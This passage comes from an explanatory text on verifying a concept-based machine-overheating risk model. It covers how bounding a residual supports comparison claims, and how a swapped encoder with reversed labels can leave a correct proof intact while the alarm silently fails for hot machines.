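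The limit on the residual allows a weaker claim about comparisons. Two residuals can differ by at most 1, and each grade of stress adds 0.8 to the score. If two machines have the same overheating value and their stress differs by more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 grades, the more stressed one always has the higher risk.

The authors can also say when the residual can affect the alarm. The concept score is the score without the residual. If the concept score is above 0.5, the alarm sounds whatever the residual is, and if it is below −0.5, the alarm stays silent. The residual can decide the outcome only in between. Suppose 4% of the test runs fall in that range. The software can flag those runs for an engineer, and in the other 96%, the two concept values alone determine whether the alarm sounds.

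Measuring a small average residual would not be enough to support either claim, because the residual could still be large in a particular run.

### A true proof about a reversed variable

Suppose the company later replaces the overheating network with one trained at another plant. That plant's database uses 1 for "temperature normal", and nobody notices. The new network's outputs match that plant's labels almost perfectly, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

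The proof about stress is still correct, and a million random edits of the stress value would still find no violation. For a hot machine, which now has an overheating value of 0, the risk rises from 5% at no stress to 35% at the highest stress level, ignoring the residual. But the highest possible score for a hot machine is 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.1, so the alarm can never sound for the machines most in danger. A cool machine now has an overheating value of 1, and at a stress of 2 its risk is 65%, which sets off the alarm.

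Someone would find the fault only by repeating the test in the first row of the statement with labels from the engineers at this plant. Labels from the other plant's database contain the same reversal, so the new network would pass. The authors should therefore record the encoder version for each measured result and withdraw those results when the encoder changes. They can keep the proof about stress, but an engineer has no reason to rely on the alarm until the first row has a new result.
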